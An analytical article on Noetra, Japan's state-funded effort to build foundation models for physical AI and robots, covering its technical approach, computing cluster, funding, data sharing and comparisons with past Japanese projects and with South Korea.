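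About ten times a second, a vision-language model takes pictures from the robot's cameras and a person's instruction, such as "put the apple in the basket", and turns them into numbers that represent the scene and the task. A smaller network combines those numbers with the current positions of the robot's joints. It starts from random movements and corrects them in a few steps until it has a short sequence that suits the task. The robot carries out the movements, and the process repeats with new pictures. The smaller network runs at about 120 cycles a second because gripping an object requires faster adjustments than the vision-language model can make.

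NVIDIA's researchers tested GR00T N1 on a humanoid robot with tasks such as picking up objects and putting them elsewhere. It succeeded in 76.8% of attempts, compared with 46.4% for an established method that had no such pre-training. With only a tenth of the demonstrations for these tasks, GR00T N1 succeeded 42.6% of the time and the established method 10.2%. Pre-training therefore let GR00T N1 do almost as well with a tenth of the demonstrations as the established method did with all of them.

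This is the best technical reason to want a foundation model for robots, because every new factory task needs demonstrations, which are expensive. But GR00T N1 still failed in almost a quarter of attempts, far too often for a production line.

### Making up for missing robot data

The web has plenty of text but very few records of a robot's joint angles and grip while it works. People usually collect these records by steering robots remotely, and an hour of steering yields at most an hour of data. NVIDIA's team had 88 hours of such recordings from its own humanoid robots.

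The researchers trained a video generator on those recordings and used it to produce 827 hours of new scenes. The generated videos did not include the commands that would make a robot move as shown, so another model estimated those commands by comparing each frame with a later one. The researchers also used a simulator to produce 780,000 more demonstrations, equivalent to 6,500 hours, in 11 hours of computing. According to NVIDIA, adding synthetic data to the real data improved the model's performance by 40%.

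Japanese researchers are working on the same problem. AIST developed a method that automatically generates training data from a single remote-controlled demonstration, according to a project summary from ABCI. It has also published a set of recordings from a two-armed robot, with advice for engineers on how to collect more. AIST's own physical AI project, planned in 2023 and due to finish in March 2027, uses automatically generated data for images, sound and three-dimensional shapes.

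Noetra wants to build a world model, which could help here by predicting how a scene will look after a given movement. Developers could use it to generate training data, and a robot could use it to compare possible movements before making one, as NTT's new system does.

All these methods are weak at representing physical contact. A generated video can look convincing even if a cup has the wrong weight or cloth slides too easily, and a robot that learns from it may drop a real cup. GENIAC (2026) reported after a July workshop for the researchers that METI plans to have the project and GENIAC jointly build datasets on friction and touch. If Noetra's shareholders contribute such measurements, Noetra will have data that foreign developers can't easily copy.

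### What Noetra leaves to other companies

At the workshop, Daisuke Okanohara described the aim as AI that can understand the real world and take concrete action. Noetra's more limited published roadmap covers understanding, reasoning and knowledge of physical properties, but doesn't include a model that sends commands to a particular robot's motors.

METI expects other companies to adapt Noetra's model with their own data and turn it into products. The robot association AIRoA is developing vision-language-action models for household robots, according to NEDO's summary of its project, and SB Intuitions is building such a model for production lines. Robot makers still have to supply the machine, its motor control and its safety systems. One reason the robot maker FANUC gives for buying shares in Noetra is the need for physical AI that understands people's instructions and perceives its surroundings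 (*Investment in Noetra Corp. to Support the Development of a Japan-Developed Multimodal*, 2026).

The division makes sense because a medium-sized company can afford to train the part that moves the robot, at least if the model is small, but not the general model underneath. Pre-training GR00T N1 took about 50,000 GPU-hours, while PLaMo-100B took more than 600,000 at the speed its developers reported.

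It also means that Noetra can meet its targets without any robot doing useful work. A model may answer questions about a video correctly and still be a poor base for controlling a robot arm. Noetra would find this out sooner if it gave early versions to robot developers and took their failures into account. The yearly releases that METI requires should help.

### Who does the research at AIST?

Noetra expects to have about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026. Yoshihisa Ijiri, who works in its development strategy office and heads SB Intuitions, told the workshop that the company would first hire and train many people together. It would then divide them among four departments covering language models, omni-modal models, world models and strategic research.

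AIST coordinates the more experimental work, which has five areas:

| Research area | Director | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and efficiency | Daisuke Okanohara, Noetra and Preferred Networks | Explain how models work, learn from little data and keep learning over time |
| Vision and 3D | Yoshihisa Ijiri, Noetra and SB Intuitions | Generate physically consistent images and video, and understand how people handle objects |
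| Speech and audio | Shinji Watanabe, Carnegie Mellon University | Handle speech, background sound, music and signals from the body |
| Robots and digital twins | Yukiyasu Domae, AIST | Let people and robots work together, and adapt to changing surroundings |
| Agents | Graham Neubig, Carnegie Mellon University | Coordinate large groups of AI agents and recognise needs that users have not stated |

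A digital twin is a computer model of a real machine or place, such as a factory. Domae's group also studies "cross-embodiment learning", in which robots with different bodies learn from each other's data. This could be especially valuable to Noetra because its shareholders include several robot makers, whose recordings would be hard to combine if every robot arm needed a separate model.

Only one of the five directors is based at AIST. Two work at an American university, which gives the project direct access to foreign research, as NEDO wanted. The other two also work on Noetra's main model. They will know which findings the developers need, but may be tempted to favour research that helps with the next release over riskier ideas that take longer.

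Continuous learning is one of the riskier ideas. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so a robot doesn't learn from its mistakes at work. Further training can make the model forget older skills, as the Swallow team found. A robot that could learn a new job without forgetting the old one would suit small factories that change products often.

### Will the weights be open?

NEDO has promised to publish the trained weights within Japan, starting while the project is still running. Noetra says only that it will make its models available externally in stages. NVIDIA calls them "open" models in its announcement but adds that the weights will go to domestic developers and companies. If only people in Japan may obtain the weights, the models will not be open-weight in the usual sense.

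The restriction exists because the government wants its money to help Japanese industry. But copies of the weights are hard to control once hundreds of companies have them. A single leak would put the weights on foreign websites, and NEDO could not recall them. NEDO would also have to decide whether a foreign robot maker's Japanese subsidiary counts as domestic.

METI wants Japanese companies to win a large share of the world market for AI robots. They can hardly do this with Noetra's model unless its licence lets them ship the weights, or a smaller model made from them, inside robots sold abroad. No licence seems to be public yet.

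NEDO will have the legal power to write one. Its special contract terms, dated 15 May 2026, require Noetra to transfer its patents to the agency without charge, along with copyright in the programs, databases and manuals it creates for the project. They also cover any other copyrighted work intended for licensing to third parties. That broad wording is useful because a file of trained parameters could arguably be a program, a database or something copyright doesn't protect.

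NEDO promises in its summary that the project will quickly share its papers and technical knowledge online, including on social media. Foreign competitors will therefore be able to read about the methods even if they can't have the model.

### Renting computers until 2028

Noetra will start by renting computers run by providers in Japan. It has not disclosed which providers or how many processors. SoftBank is an obvious candidate, since it owns a large cluster of NVIDIA GPUs and its chief executive promised to provide infrastructure.

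Rented machines should be enough for the first stage. METI's initial goal is to match the open models that Japanese companies commonly use. One example is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, like the smaller Qwen3-8B, training took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. Noetra could do that many operations in about 51 days with 2,000 H100 GPUs running at the speed Preferred Networks achieved for PLaMo-100B.

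To finish by the end of March, Noetra would have to start such a run by early February, and preferably sooner, because post-training also takes time. It could also release a smaller model first, since METI requires only that there be a model.

Noetra plans to start building its own computing centre in April 2027 and open it in June 2028. That leaves at most ten months to use the centre before NEDO's target date of March 2029 for the omni-modal model. Noetra will therefore have to settle the design and prepare the data on rented machines, then use the new ones mainly for the final training.

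### The 27,500 Rubin GPUs

The new centre will have about 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs and 13,750 of its Vera CPUs, with 140 megawatts of data centre capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* calculates that this is about 382 racks of 72 GPUs each. At the quoted prices of $5 million to $7 million a rack, they would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion. That is 80% to 110% of the state money for fiscal 2026, excluding the building, electricity and staff. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* notes that nobody has published the actual price.

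The location is also unconfirmed, as neither Noetra nor NVIDIA named one in July. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is "Noetra," the 44-Company Alliance Led by SoftBank?*, refers to a computing base in Sakai, a city near Osaka. Sakai is plausible because SoftBank bought part of Sharp's former display factory there for an AI data centre and planned a capacity of about 150 megawatts, close to what Noetra needs. Sharp is also a Noetra shareholder, and Tu (2026), in *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone*, calls Sharp's parent, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, a likely infrastructure partner.

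NVIDIA's specifications give each Rubin GPU a theoretical speed of 1.75 × 10^16 operations a second in training with 8-bit numbers. In practice, Preferred Networks got 27% of the theoretical speed from its H100s. If Noetra did equally well, the whole cluster would perform

27,500 × 0.27 × (1.75 × 10^16) ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 operations a second

Take a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and train it on 30 trillion tokens. That requires 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 operations, so the cluster would need about 19 hours. Here are some other models for comparison:

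| Training run | Operations | Time on Noetra's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.6 hours |
| LLM-jp-4 33B | 2.3 × 10^24 | 5 hours |
| Trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active | 9 × 10^24 | 19 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.2 days |
| Trillion-parameter model with all active, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | 11 days |

Real runs would take longer. It is harder to keep 27,500 GPUs busy than 1,000, machines break down, and many researchers will want to use the cluster at once. The table also leaves out video, failed experiments and reinforcement learning. Even if all this made training ten times slower, Noetra could train the trillion-parameter mixture of experts in about eight days, whereas Japanese developers have spent months on much smaller runs. A mistake like LLM-jp's wrong value of ε would then set developers back hours or days.

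### Is that a lot by American and Chinese standards?

The cluster will be very large for Japan. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that its theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers will be at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, AIST's upgraded public supercomputer.

Some American companies had comparable machines before Noetra existed. In October 2025 Amazon announced that a system with nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips was running for Anthropic. Each chip is much slower than a Rubin GPU, at about 1.3 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, but together they reach up to 6.5 × 10^20. In June 2028 Noetra's cluster will have a theoretical speed of 4.8 × 10^20, about three quarters of what Anthropic's system had in October 2025. Amazon expected Anthropic to be using twice as many Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025.

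The next American sites will be far bigger. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that OpenAI is leasing a planned data centre in Ohio with 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. That is about 57 times Noetra's 140 megawatts. SB Energy, a SoftBank Group company, will build and own the Ohio data centre.

Chinese developers publish less about their current clusters, and American export controls limit which chips they can buy. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's V3, which was trained in late 2024 on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs in less than two months. By the usual formula, the training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which Noetra's cluster could do in about seven hours. Rakuten very probably still used V3 as the base of its largest model more than a year later. A developer with a good design and good data can evidently train a useful model on a small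 cluster.

How Noetra compares with the leading companies will depend on how fast their computing grows. In three months of uninterrupted use, Noetra's cluster could perform about 10^27 operations, 28 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. But the computation used to train notable AI models has been growing about 4.6-fold a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a 2028 counterpart to Llama 3.1 405B would need 1.6 × 10^28 operations, which would take Noetra's cluster about four years.

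Noetra will probably have enough computing power to train a good open model, and certainly enough for models that fit in robots, but it will not have enough to match the largest American training runs. At the project's launch, Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, said that Japan had expanded its GPU capacity but still struggled to compete with the most advanced models, according to GENIAC's report. He considers physical AI a better opportunity because Japan is already strong in robots and manufacturing.

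## What could make Noetra fail, and what is different this time?

Noetra will have enough computing power to train a useful model, but its president, Hironobu Tamba, thinks Japan may get only one attempt. According to 中财网's *日本AI机器人Noetra* (2026), a short summary of his Reuters interview, his reason is that Noetra has brought together Japan's AI talent, and "honestly, this may be the last chance" to build up a domestic supply. *繞著地球看AI-從AI消費國到AI生產國* (張, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Japan could not turn back if it failed, but the summaries of the interview do not include that line.

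Tamba is partly right. The engineers behind PLaMo and Sarashina are among the few people in Japan who have trained large models from scratch, and many of them now depend on one project. But NTT and LLM-jp continue outside it, Sakana AI is about to start pre-training Sawara, and falling training costs will make a later attempt cheaper. The chance to win customers may not last as long. Once a factory has bought robots and trained its staff around a foreign model, a Japanese one would have to be much better to replace it. Tamba told Asia Times that such a factory's production line could also stop if a change in foreign law suddenly cut off the AI that controls it.

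### Can a trillion yen buy enough?

The state's 1 trillion yen is about $6.2 billion (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*), or an average of $1.2 billion a year. IDC calculates that the first year's money alone equals more than half of Japan's AI infrastructure market in 2025.

Noetra's funding is small compared with what large foreign AI companies spend. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, so Meta spent roughly as much every month as Noetra is to receive in five years. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, which averages nearly three times Noetra's five-year total each year. Both companies also use their machines to serve customers, so OpenAI's research spending is a fairer comparison. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion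 on computing for research and training in 2024, four times Noetra's yearly average.

The best reply is that a developer following others can reach a given level of ability for much less money. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at its assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Noetra's first-year funding would pay for more than 400 such runs. DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, which can cost far more than the final run. But even if these cost ten times as much as the final run, the total would be about $60 million, a fortieth of what the Japanese government set aside for fiscal 2026.

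Noetra can therefore afford to match a good open model of 2024, but customers will compare its models with those of 2028. Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on a model, and the cost of reaching the same level falls by two thirds each year, about the saving Preferred Networks made between PLaMo-100B and PLaMo 2. A follower would pay about $330 million after one year or $110 million after two. Noetra could afford either, but it would still be a year or two behind.

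That delay matters less if Noetra does a different job from the leaders. theCUBE Research, an American analyst firm, approves of Noetra for not trying to outdo OpenAI at general models. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, wants to use Japanese data from elderly care, disaster response, factories and the dismantling of the Fukushima nuclear plant. 凤凰网科技, relaying a Nikkei report, attributes the same choice to Japan's growing difficulty in catching up in the most advanced models, such as those for cyberdefence. Specialising is still sensible, but a robot planning an unfamiliar job also needs general reasoning, so foreign progress in that area will help Noetra's competitors too.

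### Two years is a long wait

Noetra's own cluster is due to open in June 2028, almost two years after the company's launch. In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would double about seven times by June 2028:

12 hours × 2^7 = 1,536 hours

That is about nine months of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but if it comes close, many assumptions behind Noetra's plan will be out of date before the cluster opens. The chips will also have aged, since NVIDIA plans to introduce Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028.

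In its specification for the project's outside adviser, NEDO describes progress in physical AI as fast, uneven and extremely hard to predict. The adviser must deliver quarterly reports, half-yearly policy reviews and urgent memos, and prepare alternative plans on the assumption that the model's design will change. Each recommendation must specify who should change what, and by when. This arrangement is much more flexible than a fixed five-year plan, but it can't speed up the delivery of the computers.

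Noetra also has some time because factories can't replace the software in a welding robot as casually as offices change chatbots. Shinya Kato, the IDC Japan analyst who assessed the project, points out that testing takes a long time where lives are at stake. Foreign suppliers face the same delay. Kato suggests judging Noetra early, by what it leaves out of its first reasoning model. A narrow model would suggest that someone is in charge, while one designed to please everybody would be a bad sign.

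### A hundred engineers, many of them borrowed

Noetra can afford good salaries. If it paid 100 engineers 30 million yen each (about $186,000), it would spend 3 billion yen a year, less than 1% of the first year's state money. American companies have paid far more for a few people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, each enough to pay those 100 engineers in Japan for five years.

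High pay is awkward under public contracts, however, because NEDO has to justify what it pays. It has asked its adviser to find out who counts as a top AI specialist and what a fair rate would be. Engineers on loan normally stay on their employer's pay scale, so two people doing the same work at Noetra could earn very different amounts.

Noetra and its shareholders want the same engineers. Sakana AI already has about 150 staff, more than Noetra plans for its first year, and is growing quickly. It is advertising for a *Head of Talent Management(Applied)* to design salary ranges and ways to retain staff. Preferred Networks also has other large commitments. It agreed in June to develop AI for defence and infrastructure with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and it is researching physical AI with Toyota, which is not a named Noetra investor. Asia Times expects the robotics work with Toyota to help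 the Mitsubishi project. It may help Noetra too, but all three projects will need some of the same experts.

It is unclear whether Tamba still works for SoftBank. The Next Web reports that he left to run Noetra, but 中财网 and Asia Times describe him as a current SoftBank executive. If he is, he decides what Noetra buys while working for a company that hopes to supply it.

### Two earlier national projects

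Asia Times says "a great deal of skepticism might be in order" if Noetra were just another alliance of Japanese industry and bureaucrats. The usual example of such an alliance is the Fifth Generation computer project, which the industry ministry began in 1982 to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. Japanese universities had been researching language, speech and image processing since about 1960, according to the education ministry's *我が国におけるＡＩ関連研究開発の取組* (2024).

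The researchers bet on machines designed for logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Conventional programs instead tell a computer which steps to carry out. The project built machines in which hundreds of processors drew such conclusions at the same time, along with an operating system and a programming language for them.

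The machines worked, but few people wanted them. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that they could run similar software at a much lower price, and logic programming handled messy things like speech poorly. By 1992 the ministry had spent more than 50 billion yen (about $400 million at the time), and it gave the software away. The project trained many researchers and produced respected work on parallel computing, but it did not create an industry.

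An earlier project went much better. From 1976 to 1980, the ministry brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to develop the methods and equipment for a new generation of memory chips, because they feared falling behind IBM. About 100 researchers from the five rivals worked in a joint laboratory under a scientist from a state institute that later became part of AIST. They concentrated on problems that all five companies shared, such as drawing finer patterns on silicon, while each company designed its own chips. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies led the world market for memory chips. The project was only part of the reason, since the companies also invested heavily in their own factories.

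| | Memory chips | Fifth Generation | Noetra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1976 to 1980 | 1982 to 1992 | 2026 to 2031 |
| Cost | About 70 billion yen, some 40% from the state | Over 50 billion yen from the state | Up to 1 trillion yen from the state |
| Aim | Make a product that buyers already wanted | Invent a new kind of computer | Match existing open models, then build one that understands the physical world |
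| Hardware | New production equipment | Specially designed computers | Standard NVIDIA processors |

All five companies in the chip project now own shares in Noetra, as do seven of the eight that lent researchers to the Fifth Generation project (all but Matsushita, now Panasonic). Both projects brought rivals together, so cooperation alone does not explain why the chip project succeeded and the Fifth Generation project failed. The chip makers knew what they had to produce and had customers ready to buy it. The Fifth Generation researchers committed to an unusual design for a decade.

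Noetra's early work resembles the chip project, because it has to match models that companies already use and can measure its progress against them. Its aim for fiscal 2030 is closer to that of the Fifth Generation project, since there is no agreed test for an AI that understands the physical world. Using standard processors and reviewing the plan every year should protect Noetra from following the wrong design for ten years. But the chip makers had a strong reason to make their project work because they paid more than half its cost, whereas the state is paying for all of Noetra's commissioned research.

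Asia Times cites Sakana AI and Preferred Networks as reassuring evidence that Japan also has independent developers. Both are now Noetra shareholders, and the chief executive of Preferred Networks leads Noetra's model development, so Preferred Networks can hardly serve as an independent check on the project.

### Will manufacturers hand over their data?

Noetra hopes to use data such as measurements of wear, heat and vibration from production lines, according to 商傳媒's *日本斥資兆元啟動國產AI計畫* (2026). Experienced workers used to judge these by feel. For example, a machine tool may vibrate slightly differently as its cutting edge wears down, and a model trained on data from thousands of worn tools could warn the operator before the tool spoils a part.

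Kato thinks Noetra's value depends on whether the 44 investors hand over their core data. These data are secret and help make each company's products better than its competitors'. Before sharing them, a company will want to know where Noetra stores them, who can see them and how it protects them. Companies that contribute may then demand a model suited to their own products, and Kato warns that trying to satisfy all of them could produce something "optimal for no one".

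Neither Noetra nor its investors seem to have announced a signed agreement to share data. Some investors do cooperate in pairs. For instance, SoftBank and the robot maker Yaskawa have demonstrated a system for handling soft objects. SoftBank's *AI Data Center GPU Cloud Supports the Learning Loop for Physical AI* presents this system as an example of collecting data, training a model and applying it to a robot on SoftBank's computers. Two companies can agree on terms for one task much more easily than 44 can for a common model.

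SoftBank's involvement may also make robot makers cautious. In October 2025 its parent, SoftBank Group, agreed to pay about $5.4 billion for the robot business of the Swiss company ABB, which competes directly with Fanuc and Yaskawa. Although Noetra is a separate company, Fanuc and Yaskawa have good reason to ask for strict limits on what engineers on loan from SoftBank can see.

Noetra could start with less sensitive material. It may be able to learn how metal bends or how a box slides without the exact settings a company uses to make its best steel. METI's plan allows this, because companies are to add their most secret knowledge later, to their own versions of the model. According to 台灣產經新聞網, Noetra will also follow Japan's foreign trade law when it shares the model with Japanese companies, which may reassure those worried about foreign competitors. Some of the data Akazawa mentioned,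 such as disaster response records, belong partly to public bodies, and the government could arrange access to those itself.

Even companies willing to share their data may have data that nobody else can use. The government's AI plan counts high-quality data in medicine, research and industry among Japan's strengths, but Miho Tanabe of the Daiwa Institute of Research found that some fields had made much more progress than others in preparing and using their data. Robot recordings need particular care. If an arm moves at one metre a second and the clocks of its camera and force sensor differ by a twentieth of a second, the image will show the hand five centimetres from where it was when the sensor registered contact. A model could then learn the wrong connection between images and touch data. NEDO has therefore asked its adviser to help the projects agree on data formats, labels, time stamps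 and ways to synchronise sensors, which may improve the model as much as extra GPUs would.

### The robot makers have other suppliers

In the week Noetra launched, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed to building on NVIDIA's open models for robots, Cosmos and GR00T, according to IDC. All three own shares in Noetra. They are right not to wait, since their customers want smarter robots before 2030. But each year of work with NVIDIA's models gives them software, trained staff and recordings that fit those models, which makes switching more expensive.

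Noetra can avoid competing directly with NVIDIA if its model works alongside NVIDIA's, for example by interpreting the task while GR00T produces the movements. NVIDIA has proposed such a combination, which would make Noetra useful sooner but leave Japan dependent on NVIDIA for part of the software as well as the chips. 張 notes that, according to the Asahi Shimbun, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke first at Noetra's launch.

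Small companies are pursuing the same customers as Noetra. Integral AI, a 15-person company founded in Silicon Valley by two former Google researchers, has worked with the car-parts maker Denso since 2021 on robots that learn by watching demonstrations. It was also in early talks with Toyota, Nissan and two of Noetra's founders, Sony and Honda, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Researcher Seeks to Transform Japan’s Robots With AI* (2026).

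Chinese companies are ahead of Japanese ones in humanoid robots. They were the main attraction at a Tokyo robot show in May, often with cheaper versions of technology first developed in Japan and the United States (Fortune, 2026). McKinsey's *Japan's $100 billion opportunity in general-purpose robotics* finds no Japanese company among the top ten suppliers of humanoids, though a team at Waseda University built the first full-scale one in the early 1970s. Japan now files about 1,100 patents a year in the field, compared with 1,560 in the United States and 7,700 in China. Patents are a crude measure, but the Chinese company AgiBot has also built its 10,000th humanoid, while most Japanese projects are still in research and development. This gap matters for Noetra because robots at work can supply the data it lacks.

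The humanoid market is still small enough that its leading suppliers could change. IDC expects sales of commercial humanoids in Japan to rise about 3.3-fold, from 14.2 billion yen in 2027 to more than 47 billion in 2030, while the number sold grows more than fivefold. That implies the average price will fall by roughly a third. Japanese makers will have to compete on cost as well as intelligence, and a better foundation model won't make motors or gearboxes cheaper. Japanese makers are in a much better position in factory robots, where they already have the customers.

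### South Korea drops the losers

South Korea also wants independence in AI, but it chose to make its developers compete. In August 2025 its science ministry selected five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build their own models with state-funded GPUs and data. It planned to review the teams about every six months and reduce their number each time.

Two teams lost their places at the first review, in January 2026. NC AI's scores were too low. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, failed because its model's image encoder used parameters that Alibaba had trained for Qwen, which the ministry did not accept as independent development. In Japan, by contrast, GENIAC helped pay for Rakuten's model, which very probably took its whole base from DeepSeek. The Korean ministry then reopened the competition for one place and gave it to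 a smaller company, Motif Technologies.

The strongest entrant in the first round was LG's K-EXAONE, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. LG reported that it performed about as well as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the model Preferred Networks compared PLaMo 3.0 Prime with two months later. LG had been building language models for years, so five months of state support cannot explain all of K-EXAONE's performance. Still, a Korean company had already reached roughly the level that METI has set as Noetra's first goal.

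Frequent eliminations may lead developers to focus on the next test score instead of trying ideas that take two years, and having several teams divides a small country's best engineers. Noetra avoids both problems, and a model for robots probably needs more than six months between evaluations. But the Korean ministry could remove Naver Cloud and still have three teams, whereas NEDO has no other team to take over if Noetra does badly.

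NEDO could get some of the benefit of competition without paying for a second project by running the same tests each year on models from Noetra, LLM-jp, NTT and Sakana AI, and publishing the scores. If developers with a small fraction of the money scored as well, the stage-gate committee would have good grounds to cut Noetra's budget.
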